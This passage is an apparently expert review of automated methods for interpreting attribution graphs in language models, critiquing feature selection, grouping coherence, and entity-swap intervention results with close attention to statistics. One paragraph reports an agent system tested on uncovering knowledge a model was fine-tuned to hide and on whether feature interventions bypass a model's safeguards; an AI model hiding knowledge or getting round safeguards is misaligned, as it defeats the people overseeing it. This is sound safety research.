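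In the first, the model continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph had several groups related to rivers, though the prompt doesn't mention water, and the model's next words were "of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. A simpler explanation is that "North Fork" is usually the name of a river, so river features would make "Fork" more likely even without a plan for the following words. The case for planning would be stronger if suppressing the river groups left "Fork" in place but changed what came after it.

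The second sentence was about a film that "won the Academy Award for Best", and the model continued with "Animated". The graph for this sentence had separate groups for animation, documentary and other award categories, which suggests that the model represented several plausible answers in parallel.

Grouping 1,000 graphs at about 5 cents each would cost roughly $50, plus the cost of the ratings. Finding two interesting graphs for that price is useful, but it is weak evidence of how common such graphs are, because the team reviewed only ten. Reading a random sample of the 990 rejected graphs would help estimate how many interesting ones the ratings missed.

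The search could also favour mistakes. GPT-5.4 saw the prompt, the prediction, the group names and some feature descriptions, but not the activating texts. If the pipeline misnamed a group, the result could look like a hidden concept or an unexpected mechanism and get a high rating.

### Choosing which features to describe

The cost of describing a graph depends on how many features it includes. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, select a small set of cross-layer transcoder features first and describe only those. They compare the model's computation on a prompt with its computation on a corrupted version. For feature f at one token, the score is

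S(f) = Σₛ (Δa · W(s)) · g(s),

where Δa is the difference in the feature's activation between the two versions, W(s) is what the feature writes to a later site s for each unit of activation, and g(s) is the gradient of the output measure at that site. They keep the K features with the largest scores, ignoring the sign.

One of Chen and colleagues' tasks uses sentences such as "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", which should end with "Arthur". They measure how much a selection of features leaves out by the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of a replacement model that uses only the selected features. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. On the small model Llama-3.2-1B, 100 features gave a divergence of 1.13. A random selection needed about 4,000 features to do as well, which they describe as a 40-fold gap.

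This comparison overstates the saving, because an average prompt activates only 4,188 features in that model and the random selection had to include nearly all of them. Selecting the most active features is a more realistic alternative, and it reached 1.08 with 400 features. On Gemma-2-2B, it needed 800 features to reach 0.70, compared with 0.74 for the 100 that PIE selected. Against this alternative, the saving is roughly four- to eightfold.

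A second version of the method also measures how much two features contribute together beyond the sum of their separate contributions, and uses this to keep features that narrowly miss the cutoff. With 50 features, it did about as well as the basic version did with 75.

The team estimates that describing and evaluating 100 features costs at most $2.35 per prompt, compared with about $98 for all the active features in Llama-3.2-1B. But on the name task, 100 features recovered only 34 percent of the preference for the correct name in Llama-3.2-1B and 39 percent in Gemma-2-2B. Stricter selection can also remove parts of the structure. A feature active on the "and" between "Arthur" and "Ruby" was in the set of 100 but not in the set of 50.

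PIE doesn't group the features it selects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that describing and scoring features one at a time misses how the features work together.

### Asking questions about the graph

A language model can also explore a graph without sorting it into groups. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of several language-model agents that answers questions in plain English, such as whether irrelevant features are driving a prediction. The agents follow the graph's edges from node to node, which gives them information that GPT-5 mini lacks in the grouping pipeline. They need no additional training, but they receive written instructions and tools for each kind of task, such as a tool for changing a feature's activation.

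Tan and colleagues tested the system on three safety-related tasks: detecting irrelevant features in the circuits behind a probe (a classifier trained on a model's activations), uncovering knowledge that a model was fine-tuned to hide, and examining whether interventions on features could bypass a model's safeguards. On all three, the system did at least about as well as specialised methods that don't use attribution graphs.

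The result is promising because one system handled three quite different tasks, but it doesn't show how much the graph contributed. The agents may have succeeded partly because they could plan, try several tools and revise their answers. Running the same agents with every tool except the graph would show how much the graph adds.

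## Are the groups coherent and stable?

Groups with plausible names can still leave out much of the circuit, mix unrelated features or fail to persist when the prompt changes. Researchers can check for these faults without intervening on the model, because the graph and the recorded activations contain most of the evidence. Birardi and Paulo ran several such checks on probe prompting, with mixed results. Some of the most favourable scores measure little more than whether the groups follow the method's own rules.

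### How much of the graph do the groups keep?

Neuronpedia calculates two scores for a selection of features. In both, features outside the selection count as error terms, parts of the computation the graph doesn't explain. Completeness is the share of the nodes' direct input that comes from selected features or prompt tokens, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. Replacement is the share of influence that travels from the prompt tokens to the output entirely through selected features.

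The miniature graph used earlier to explain influence shows the difference. Suppose its Dallas feature gets all its input from the prompt tokens, and a researcher keeps only the Dallas and Texas features. The selection then explains 0.7 of the input to "Austin" (0.5 from Texas and 0.2 from Dallas), 0.8 of the input to Texas (all of it from Dallas) and all of the input to Dallas. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.6 for their influence,

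completeness = (1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.81.

Only two unbroken routes lead from the tokens to the answer, one straight from the Dallas feature and one through Texas, so

replacement = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60.

Replacement is lower because one missing feature breaks a whole route, whereas completeness counts each step separately.

On the real Dallas graph, the automatic grouping scores 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the human version on Neuronpedia. But the automatic method kept 458 features and the human version only about 20, so the higher scores don't clearly show that the automatic method is better. A plain list of the 458 most influential features, with no groups or names, would probably score at least as well.

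Even the full graph scores below 1, because the transcoder's error terms remain. In Birardi's 2025 run, the full Dallas graph scored 0.90 for completeness and 0.72 for replacement, and the 39 features he selected from it scored 0.83 and 0.57. Those 39 features did about as well as the 458 in the later run. More features from the same graph should normally raise replacement, so the two runs probably differed in some other way, and it isn't safe to compare their scores.

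Neither score depends on how a researcher groups the selected features. In the miniature example, merging Dallas and Texas into one supernode, or swapping their names, would change neither score. Birardi sorted 39 nodes in the circuit for Michael Jordan's sport in three different ways, and all three versions had a completeness score of about 0.81 and a replacement score of about 0.49. A researcher can use the scores to detect that a selection omits too much, but not to tell whether its groups are right.

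### Comparison with simpler clusterings

To compare the groupings themselves, Birardi used other measures on the same three versions of the Michael Jordan circuit. The first version came from probe prompting. The second came from cosine clustering, which groups features with similar activations on the seed prompt's tokens, and the third from layer-adjacency clustering, which groups features from nearby layers with similar influence.

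| Grouping | Peak-token consistency | Activation-pattern similarity | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 0.425 | 0.762 | 0.124 |
| Cosine clustering | 0.183 | 0.130 | −0.386 |
| Layer-adjacency clustering | 0.301 | 0.415 | 0.707 |

For a group, peak-token consistency is the share of members that peak on the same token. Activation-pattern similarity measures how closely the members' activations correlate. The silhouette score, also used to evaluate ADAG, is high when clusters are compact and well separated.

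Peak-token consistency is a circular test of probe prompting. The method names most features after the words on which they peak and then merges features with the same name, so its groups are bound to score well on a measure of shared peaks. The two rival methods don't use the probes. Birardi calls the silhouette score of layer-adjacency clustering trivial because that method groups nearby layers to begin with. His objection is fair, but it applies equally to his own best result, which is on peak-token consistency.

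Given this advantage, 0.425 is surprisingly low, probably because output-promoting features share a group if they have the same target, even if one peaks on "is" and another on "the". The negative silhouette for cosine clustering is also odd, since Birardi chose its settings to maximise that score. He may have calculated the final scores in a different space than he used for clustering.

The activation-pattern scores are more informative. Cosine clustering groups features that look alike on the seed prompt, yet the activation-pattern similarity within its groups is only 0.130. If Birardi measured this on the probes, as his interpretation suggests, features that look alike on one prompt often respond differently on others. That supports writing probes, but not his particular rules. A clustering algorithm given the same probe activations would have been a fairer comparison.

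A simple way to avoid this circularity is to form the groups on one set of probes and score them on another. If the "Texas" group is real, its members should still respond alike to sentences that were not used to form it. The new test would be worth running on more circuits too, since the published comparison covers only one and has no significance tests.

Similar activations are also a poor guide to importance. Birardi found almost no correlation between a feature's activation strength and its influence (r = 0.02). A coherent group can therefore consist mostly of features that hardly affect the answer.

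### Are there really four roles?

The rules sort features into single-token detectors, concept detectors, relationship features and output-promoting features. If these groups reflect real divisions among the features, an algorithm that isn't given the rules should produce similar groups. Birardi and Paulo tested this on about 8,000 features from their four domains, using six standardised measures for each feature.

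No criterion selected four groups. With Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the most similar clusters, silhouette scores levelled off at eight clusters. A Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, fitted best with ten clouds after a penalty for each additional one. A density-based algorithm, which finds crowded regions and ignores stray points, produced 13 clusters.

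These higher numbers may also be wrong. Each circuit has only four or five probes, so several of the measures can take only a few values, and many features share the same ones. A density-based algorithm can count the features at each value as a separate group. A Gaussian mixture may also need several components to fit one group that isn't bell-shaped. The disagreement between 8, 10 and 13 suggests that the data have no obvious number of groups.

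A better test of the rules is whether the clusters respect their boundaries. The adjusted Rand index measures this by taking every pair of features and checking whether two groupings agree on keeping the pair together or apart. If R is the share of pairs on which they agree and E is the share expected by chance for groups of those sizes, then

adjusted Rand index = (R − E) / (1 − E).

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose one method sorts four features into {A, B} and {C, D}, and another sorts them into {A, B, C} and {D}. The methods agree on whether two features belong together for three of the six pairs, but random groupings with the same group sizes would agree on three pairs on average, so the index is 0.

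Birardi and Paulo found that agreement with the rules was 0.51 for four k-means clusters and 0.62 for ten Gaussian mixture clusters. They conclude that the four roles are a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure. That is a reasonable reading of the second figure, since agreement would be low if the ten clusters cut across the roles. But the rules and the algorithms use largely the same measurements, so moderate agreement is a modest result.

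Agreement also varies between domains. With four clusters, it was 0.60 for products, 0.50 for books, 0.35 for US states and 0.24 for paintings. The low figure for states matters most, because capitals are the standard test case and supply most of the circuits.

The single-token detector role seems to mix two kinds of features. In every domain, these detectors fall into two separate regions on a two-dimensional map of the measurements. Birardi and Paulo attribute the split to a fallback branch in the rules that collects two different populations of features. The order of the rules may also contribute, since it lets a late-layer feature that peaks only on "is" count as a detector of that word. Listing the layers and peak words of the features in each region would show whether it does.

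Moving any of the four main thresholds by 10 percent changed the role of at most 1.5 percent of all features and fewer than 4 percent of those close to a threshold. However, the team reports in the same paper's limitations section that it ran no formal sensitivity sweep. The two statements are compatible if a formal sweep means changing several thresholds together and tracking the effects on the finished groups and the interventions. On that reading, individual roles are stable under small threshold changes, but the stability of the groups remains untested.

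### Do features keep their groups on other prompts?

If a group represents a concept, its features should reappear when the same concept comes up in another prompt. In 2025, Birardi checked how many of the 39 features from the Dallas circuit behaved alike on the Dallas and Oakland probes. Twenty-five (64 percent) did, and these were in early layers, with an average layer of 6.3, compared with 16.4 for the other 14.

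He interprets this as shared early features followed by late ones that specialise in particular answers. The finding is plausible, but the two sets of probes share most of their wording. The groups that carried over were those for "is", "of", "capital", "containing" and "seat", and two relationship groups for "capital" and "containing". Features that respond to these words should behave alike in both circuits whether or not the model has a general procedure for finding capitals.

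The 2026 analysis covers 97 entities, including all 50 states. It measures the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. At the states' average of 0.465, two circuits with 100 features each would share about 63. The table gives this overlap for each domain, then shows what happened to the features that appear in two circuits.

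| Domain | Overlap, all layers | Early layers | Late layers | Same group | Expected change | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 76.6% | 16.2% | 7.3% |
| Books | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 | 47.5% | 12.8% | 39.7% |
| Products | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 65.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| Paintings | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 | 71.0% | 9.9% | 19.1% |

Birardi and Paulo present the overlap as evidence that features persist when a prompt is reworded. They wrote five prompts for each entity, all calling for the same answer. But the published figure for states is an average over 1,225 pairs, which is the number of ways to pair 50 states. Pairing the five prompts within each state would give 500. The numbers for the other domains fit the same pattern, so the overlap seems to compare different entities, such as Texas and Ohio, rather than different prompts about Texas.

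This changes what the figures mean. Overlap between Texas and Ohio is desirable for a feature that represents capitals, but a bad sign for one labelled "Texas". Overlap was above chance in every domain, as expected for circuits from prompts with similar wording. If the figures did compare phrasings, they would be less encouraging, because fewer than half of the features in two graphs for the same state would appear in both.

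Shared features behave consistently. Their activation patterns had a stability above 0.90 in every domain, and they peaked on the same token in 85 to 98 percent of cases. The selection of features for the graph is less consistent, especially in late layers.

For US states, 76.6 percent of shared features kept the same group, which is a good result for rules that used no information about the other circuit. For books, only 47.5 percent did. Birardi and Paulo suspect that their software failed to match literary names such as "Anna Karenina" and so counted some acceptable changes as inconsistent. Reading a sample of the 39.7 percent counted as inconsistent would show how many are matching errors.

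Much of the stability comes from early features, and the stable groups are mostly not the ones that produce the answer. Between two states, the features that keep their group carry 53 percent of the total influence, but their share is only 16.3 percent in layers 16 and above. For books, the figures are 25 and 4.3 percent.

The "expected change" column needs some caution too. It includes features that belong to "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas circuit and "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland circuit. There were 15 of these among the 29 features that changed groups between the two. Birardi and Paulo count them as appropriate, since each name matches the right answer. But a transcoder feature writes the same thing into the model wherever it is active. If one feature helps both answers, it probably promotes capitals or city names in general, and neither name describes it well. (The paper's own totals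 for the 29 features don't add up, with 27 appropriate changes and four inconsistent ones.)

Birardi and Paulo's larger analysis also showed that the original example was atypical. Dallas and Oakland were more similar than about 93% of all pairs of states, and the averages were 10 to 15 percentage points below the figures first reported for that pair. Paintings were an exception to the layer pattern as well, with slightly more overlap in the middle layers (0.311) than in the early ones, and the team has no firm explanation.

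### Would an untrained model produce similar features?

Coherent groups are only interesting if they reflect something the model learned. One way to check is to apply the same tools to a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for automated descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model with random weights.

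A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature. Scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped across the layers. A control gave every token a fresh random embedding each time it appeared, and its scores were close to chance.

The random-network control helps explain the result, because even a random network receives a consistent signal for each word. An autoencoder can recover a "Texas" feature from that signal although the network has learned nothing about Texas. The description "the word Texas" is then accurate and gets a high score. Heap and colleagues also show with small artificial networks that random layers can preserve, or even strengthen, such sparse structure in their input.

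A different measure did separate the models. If p(t) is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

is zero for a feature that is active on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more. In trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it stayed low. The gap in description scores was also wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues are careful not to claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. Their conclusion is that a high average score doesn't prove it.

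Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, follow up with the opposite experiment, keeping the trained model (mainly Gemma-2-2B) and randomising parts of the autoencoder. In their most successful version, the direction each feature writes must stay close to a random starting direction. Descriptions of these features were almost as accurate as those for a normal autoencoder (0.87 compared with 0.90), and the features did about as well in a test of editing facts (0.73 compared with 0.72).

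That version is only partly random, because training could still change its features considerably. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Stricter versions did worse. When the written directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. When the team instead fixed the directions that determine when each feature is active, only about 30 percent of the features had description scores above 0.7.

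Neither team tested transcoders, and Korznikov and colleagues say that the size of the gaps may not carry over to them. The warning is still relevant to probe prompting, because a random network could also produce some of its groups. For example, a single-token detector in layer 0 that peaks on "is" only needs to tell words apart. Groups such as "Say (Austin)" should be much harder to reproduce, since a random network has not learned to prepare the name of a capital.

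Running the probes and rules on a randomised copy of Gemma-2-2B, with transcoders trained on that copy, would quantify this difference. If the rules still produced "Say (Austin)" groups for this copy, the names would come from the wording of the probes.

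## Do interventions on the model confirm the groups?

If a group of features stands for Minnesota, activating it in place of the model's features for Indiana should make the model answer as if the question were about Minnesota. An entity swap tests this by suppressing one entity's features, amplifying another's, and checking whether the answer changes to match. Unlike the coherence checks, a swap can show that a group with a sensible name has no matching effect on the model.

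In the best-known swap, Lindsey and colleagues used California features to change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Neuronpedia added tools for similar experiments in August 2025, and Lin (2025) demonstrated them on the Dallas graph in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Suppressing the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin considers such results strong evidence for the circuit, but not proof.

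A few chosen examples can't show how often swaps fail. Birardi and Paulo therefore tested 2,762 pairs of entities under many settings. The abstract of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports a total of 45,596 interventions, but the appendix reports 44,596.

### One swap, step by step

In Birardi and Paulo's main example, the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Fort Wayne is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Indianapolis". The target is Minnesota, whose capital is Saint Paul. Probe prompting has already grouped the features in each state's own attribution graph. The swap then has four steps:

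1. The software suppresses the groups for Indiana and its capital by multiplying what their features write into the model by −2.
2. It amplifies the matching groups for Minnesota by a factor of 20.
3. The model processes the Fort Wayne prompt with these changes and generates ten tokens.
4. The software searches the output for Minnesota's capital.

The model's prediction changes from "Indianapolis" to "St", the beginning of "St. Paul".

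Taken literally, a factor of −2 reverses a feature's contribution and doubles its size, though Birardi and Paulo describe it as driving the contribution towards zero. They also let attention change during the swap, although they built the graphs with frozen attention patterns. Changes can then spread along routes missing from the graph, which makes the test more realistic but, they suspect, also explains some of the failures.

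A swap counts as a hit if the output passes any of three checks:

- The full answer appears in the output.
- The first token is part of the answer, as "Mark" is part of "Mark Zuckerberg".
- Any informative word of the answer with at least three letters appears as a whole word.

Birardi and Paulo adopted these checks after reading outputs that a stricter rule had scored as misses. Most of those outputs gave the right answer one token late or in a different spelling. But the new rule is lenient enough that the state name "Oklahoma" would count as a hit for "Oklahoma City" unless their list of excluded words covers it. A swap from a painting by Georges Seurat to one by Claude Monet counted even though "Georges" remained the dominant name in the output. The same rule applies to the controls, so the gap between the groups and the controls is more informative than either rate alone.

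### Four kinds of question

Every prompt requires an intermediate step. Birardi and Paulo call the three concepts involved the input, intermediate and answer fields.

| Domain | Example prompt | Input → intermediate → answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | The capital of the state containing Fort Wayne is | city → state → capital | 2,450 |
| Books | The author of the book featuring Holden Caulfield is | character → book → author | 90 |
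| Products | The company that makes the iPhone was founded by | product → company → founder | 132 |
| Paintings | The first name of the painter of Nighthawks is | painting → painter → first name | 90 |

Each direction of a pair is counted separately, so 50 states give 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairs. Birardi and Paulo developed their rules mainly on state capitals and applied them unchanged to the other domains. This guards against rules that work on only one kind of sentence, though all four domains involve two-step factual recall.

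The basic comparison is a matched random control. For each swap, the software instead suppresses and amplifies the same number of random features, with the same spread over the layers. It takes these features from outside all the concept groups and repeats the process with three different random sets.

A control with random concepts is necessary because almost any strong disturbance changes some answers. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), steering a model with hazard-related concepts corrected some of its errors, but the effect did not differ significantly from that of random concepts (p = 0.84). Without the control, the corrections would have looked like evidence that the hazard-related concepts worked.

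### Removing an answer is easier than replacing it

All the results in the next table use all three fields, a suppression factor of −2 and an amplification factor of 20.

| Domain | Target answer appears: groups | Target answer appears: random | Original answer suppressed: groups | Original answer suppressed: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 31.4% | 4.6% | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 6.7% | 0.0% | 64.4% | 88.1% |
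| Products | 23.5% | 0.5% | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 0.0% | 37.8% | 74.4% |

The groups produced the target answer more often than random features in every domain, but only six times out of 90 for books and four times out of 90 for paintings.

Intervening on random features suppressed the original answer more often than intervening on the groups did in three of the four domains, so losing the answer is poor evidence that a group has the right label. This also applies to rival methods when researchers test a group by removing it and checking whether the correct answer becomes less likely.

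Birardi and Paulo explain the difference by arguing that any feature set large enough to cover the source entity's circuit can suppress its answer, whatever the features represent, while redirection requires specific features. Coverage is an odd explanation for the random sets, though, because they come from outside the concept groups. The control also amplifies random features by a factor of 20, so a simpler explanation is that it disrupts the model's output in general.

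Producing "Saint Paul" is harder because the amplified features have to make it more likely than every other token, including the names of 49 other capitals. In 63.3 percent of the US pairs, the swap removed the original capital without producing the target.

A second measure compares the target only with the other valid answers in its domain. If ℓ(e, t) is the logit of the first token of answer e at output position t, the margin of target B is

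margin = max over t ≤ 10 of [ℓ(B, t) − max over e ≠ B of ℓ(e, t)].

A positive margin means the target ranked above all the other answers at least once in the first ten tokens. Books had the largest gap of the four domains, with an average margin of 6.70 using the groups and −0.73 using random features, but only 6.7 percent of the book swaps were hits.

The two results are compatible because the margin compares only author tokens. The groups made the right author much more likely than the other authors, but unrelated tokens often ranked higher still. The book features therefore carried the right information, and something else in the intervention was spoiling the output.

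### Leaving out the input features

The input field was a large part of the problem. Birardi and Paulo repeated the swaps with every combination of the three fields. The hit rates at a strength of 20 were as follows.

| Fields changed | US states | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Intermediate | 24.1% | 63.3% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Answer | 19.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
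| Input and intermediate | 15.8% | 15.6% | 2.3% | – |
| Input and answer | 15.9% | 4.4% | 3.8% | – |
| Intermediate and answer | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 1.1% |
| All three | 31.5% | 5.6% | 23.5% | 3.3% |

(The last row differs from the earlier table by one hit each for books and paintings. Birardi and Paulo don't report two of the combinations for paintings.)

Adding the character features to a book swap lowered the hit rate from 66.7 to 5.6 percent. A swap from Holden Caulfield to Katniss Everdeen that left out those features worked almost perfectly. The software suppressed 11 features and amplified 63. The probability of "Suzanne" reached about 0.95, and the title *The Hunger Games* appeared later in the output.

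Input features mainly represent the text the model is reading. Amplifying them signals to later layers that a certain name is in the text, which isn't the same as asking the model for the corresponding author. The model may then continue from that name instead of answering the question.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It scores sparse autoencoder features in two versions of Gemma-2 separately for how well they match the input and how well they affect the output. One feature responded strongly to tokens such as "primary". Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing "primary school". Features with high output scores gave more coherent results. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also found, in three models, that choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering.

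This makes it harder to judge labels by swaps. A group called "Dallas" can accurately detect the city and still do badly in a swap, because detecting the word is different from producing the answer. Low hit rates for the input field are therefore weak evidence against its labels.

In their summary across the four domains, Birardi and Paulo report hit rates of 4.8 percent for the input field alone, 28.5 percent for the intermediate field and 24.7 percent for the answer field. Averaging the figures in the table gives 5.3, 24.4 and 13.3 percent. The fields rank in the same order, but the answer field's hit rate is considerably lower than in the summary.

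### Too much strength destroys the answer

At the default strength of 20, the model's output after a swap from Ohio to Oklahoma began with "AddTagHelper", a fragment of computer code. At a strength of 5, the same swap was a hit. A swap from Indiana to Arkansas produced "tonode" at 20 and "Little Rock" at 5. Birardi and Paulo examined 42 failed Oklahoma swaps, and 37 of them became hits when the strength was reduced to 5.

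One bad token can ruin the whole output, because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next. In a swap from Minnesota to Florida, the model first wrote "Beach". The probability of "Tallahassee" rose to about 30 percent three tokens later, but by then the sentence had already gone wrong.

Earlier steering research found the same trade-off between effect and quality. In an example from Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering A Case Study in Mitigating Social Biases*, the model's output drifted from ordinary use of "he" and "she" to gender in nursing and then to gender in teaching as the steering strength increased. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a comparison in which stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method tested. In an experiment on image generators, strong suppression moved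 between 44.7 and 100 percent of activations outside their normal range of sizes, depending on the autoencoder. A model's behavior in such a state may reveal little about its normal processing.

Birardi and Paulo measured the disturbance as the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the swap. In 30 observations on US states, no swap with a divergence of 12 or more was a hit, and only seven of the 19 below 12 were. A moderate disturbance therefore seems necessary for a hit but far from sufficient.

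When a swap missed, the software searched for a better strength. It tried seven values from 0.1 to 20 in ascending order and stopped at the first hit. If none worked, it tried six more in the range where the predictions changed fastest. Of the hits it found for the groups, 47 percent were near a strength of 2.4 and 40 percent near 6.9.

Birardi and Paulo conclude that two levels of strength are effective. But the search starts low and stops at the first success, so it finds the weakest strength that works among those tried, which may not be the best. Neither 2.4 nor 6.9 is among the seven values they list, although they attribute 93 percent of the hits to that first pass. The two peaks may therefore reflect the values the software tried rather than a property of the model.

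Lower strengths don't always help. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the target's margin was 8.34 at a strength of 20 but only 0.31 at 5. Lindsey and colleagues also needed stronger changes when they replaced Texas with something other than a US state. They suggest that features for non-states fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt.

Amplifying features more strongly can't make up for amplifying too few of them. Amplifying all 67 features for Facebook produced the name of its founder, but amplifying only the ten most influential didn't at any strength from 20 to 200. The useful information was apparently spread over many features, most of which would have looked unimportant individually. Strengths of 50, 100 and 200 also failed to correct any of 80 near misses in three domains.

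### The best of many attempts

Birardi and Paulo's headline results combine the search over field subsets with the search over strengths. For each pair, they keep the best result.

| Domain | All fields, strength 20 | All fields, best strength | Best subset, strength 20 | Best subset and strength | Random, best set and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 31.4% | 43.1% | 69.8% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
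| Books | 6.7% | 15.6% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products | 23.5% | 25.8% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 11.1% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Choosing the best of many attempts raises a success rate even if none of the attempts is especially good. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At least one of the settings worked for 72.8 percent of the US pairs. Trying several settings raises this figure, since an intervention that works 4.6 percent of the time would work at least once in seven attempts 28 percent of the time. A user who had to choose a setting beforehand would succeed less often. Changing the state and capital at a strength of 20 worked for 43.6 percent of pairs, and the researchers chose even that combination after seeing the results.

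The groups had more chances than the control to get a good result by luck. For each pair, the groups had seven field subsets and the control had three random sets, and both also had the strength search. Birardi and Paulo call the comparison symmetric because both sides follow the same rule for choosing the best result.

The column for all fields at the best strength gives a stricter comparison, because it uses one set of features for the groups but the best of three for the control. The groups still scored higher in all four domains, with 43.1 percent against 0.7 for states, 15.6 against 0 for books, 25.8 against 7.6 for products and 11.1 against 1.1 for paintings. These results are better evidence than the larger headline figures that the groups contain specific information.

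The random result for US states can't be right as reported. Random sets succeeded 4.6 percent of the time on average before the search, so the best of three sets plus a search should succeed at least that often, but the reported rate is 0.7 percent. A 4.6 percent rate over 7,350 runs means about 338 successes. With three runs per pair, these must cover between 113 and 338 pairs, or 4.6 to 13.8 percent of all pairs. Another table in the paper gives the rate before the search as 0.2 percent.

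The figures probably come from different runs or scoring rules, although Birardi and Paulo say they scored every condition the same way. The error doesn't reverse the conclusion. Even if 13.8 percent is the correct rate before the search, it is well below the 31.4 percent that the groups achieved with a single set and no search. If random features had seven independent attempts at 4.6 percent each, they would reach 28 percent, still far below the groups' 69.8 percent for the best subset.

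### Matching influence instead of number

Random features may also fail because they have little influence on the answer, so Birardi and Paulo add a second control. They calculate the total influence of the features in the most successful version of each labelled swap. They then rank all the features in each entity's graph by influence and take them from the top until they reach the same total. They use this set without dividing it into fields and run the same search over strengths.

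These influence-matched sets produced the target for 4.2 percent of the US pairs, compared with 72.8 percent for the groups. Only the groups succeeded in 1,686 pairs, and only the matched sets succeeded in five. For books, the rates were 4.4 percent for the matched sets and 77.8 percent for the groups. For paintings, the rates were 7.1 and 16.1 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant in the 56 pairs tested.

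For products, the rates were 1.1 percent for the control and 50.0 percent for the groups, although the headline rate for the groups is 41.7 percent. Both tables are described as covering 132 pairs, but the 50.0 percent rate seems to come from a subset of 90. Its table lists 44 pairs in which only the groups succeeded and none in which only the control did, which fits 45 hits for the groups and 1 for the control out of 90. The headline rate equals 55 hits out of 132, so it is the better estimate for the whole domain.

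The influence-matched control rules out the explanation that the groups succeed just because they include the most influential features. However, it has only one set per pair, compared with seven subsets for the groups, and its sets contain fewer features because a few of the highest-ranked ones are enough to match the total influence. The random control matches the number of features but not their influence. A control that matched both would be more convincing than the two separate controls.

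### Automatic and human groups for Dallas

The Dallas graph is the only one in the study with published human-made groups. Birardi and Paulo used it to compare human and automatic grouping directly. The task was to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about each of the 49 other states.

| Features amplified | States successfully redirected | Average features per attempt | Average influence per attempt |
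|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 | 0.067 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 | 0.014 |
| 10 most influential | 3 of 49 | 10 | 0.051 |
| 21 most influential | 3 of 49 | 21 | 0.073 |
| 100 most influential | 6 of 49 | 100 | 0.146 |
| 200 most influential | 1 of 49 | 200 | 0.197 |
| Human groups, shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

The automatic and human groups did about equally well, since a difference of two states out of 49 is too small to favour either. But the human groups needed four features per attempt, compared with almost 100 for the automatic ones. Each human feature had about five times the influence of an automatic one on average, and interventions on the human groups typically succeeded at a lower strength (2.0 compared with 4.1). For understanding the circuit, the human groups are the better explanation because they achieve about the same result with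 far fewer features.

The comparison tests only the amplification half of the swap. In every row, the software used the automatic groups to suppress the source state's features, an average of 1,253 per state. The human groups only determined which features to amplify. The comparison also has a single target, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to other circuits.

The shuffled control keeps the 22 human features but swaps their labels, so a set meant to contain Texas features may contain features for something else. It failed completely, which seems to show that the labels matter, but some of the failure may be due to weaker features rather than wrong labels. The shuffled sets had an average influence of only 0.004, compared with 0.014 for the correctly labelled sets.

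*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in another form of steering. Random vectors were too weak to be a fair control, so it used shuffled representations instead. For Dallas, one could shuffle the labels many times and keep only the versions whose influence matches that of the original sets.

When Birardi and Paulo removed the automatic labels from the 21, 100 and 200 most influential features and amplified each set as a whole, the features redirected 6, 12 and 2 percent of the states. In an earlier version of the experiment, the rates were 63, 69 and 82 percent, about the same as for the groups, but the software had given these features the automatic labels and used them to select field subsets.

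The top 200 features with labelled subsets matched the automatic groups exactly, at 82 percent, and about 90 percent of the top 21 features were already in the automatic groups. Much of the method's success therefore comes from using the labels to exclude features, rather than from finding features that an influence ranking would miss.

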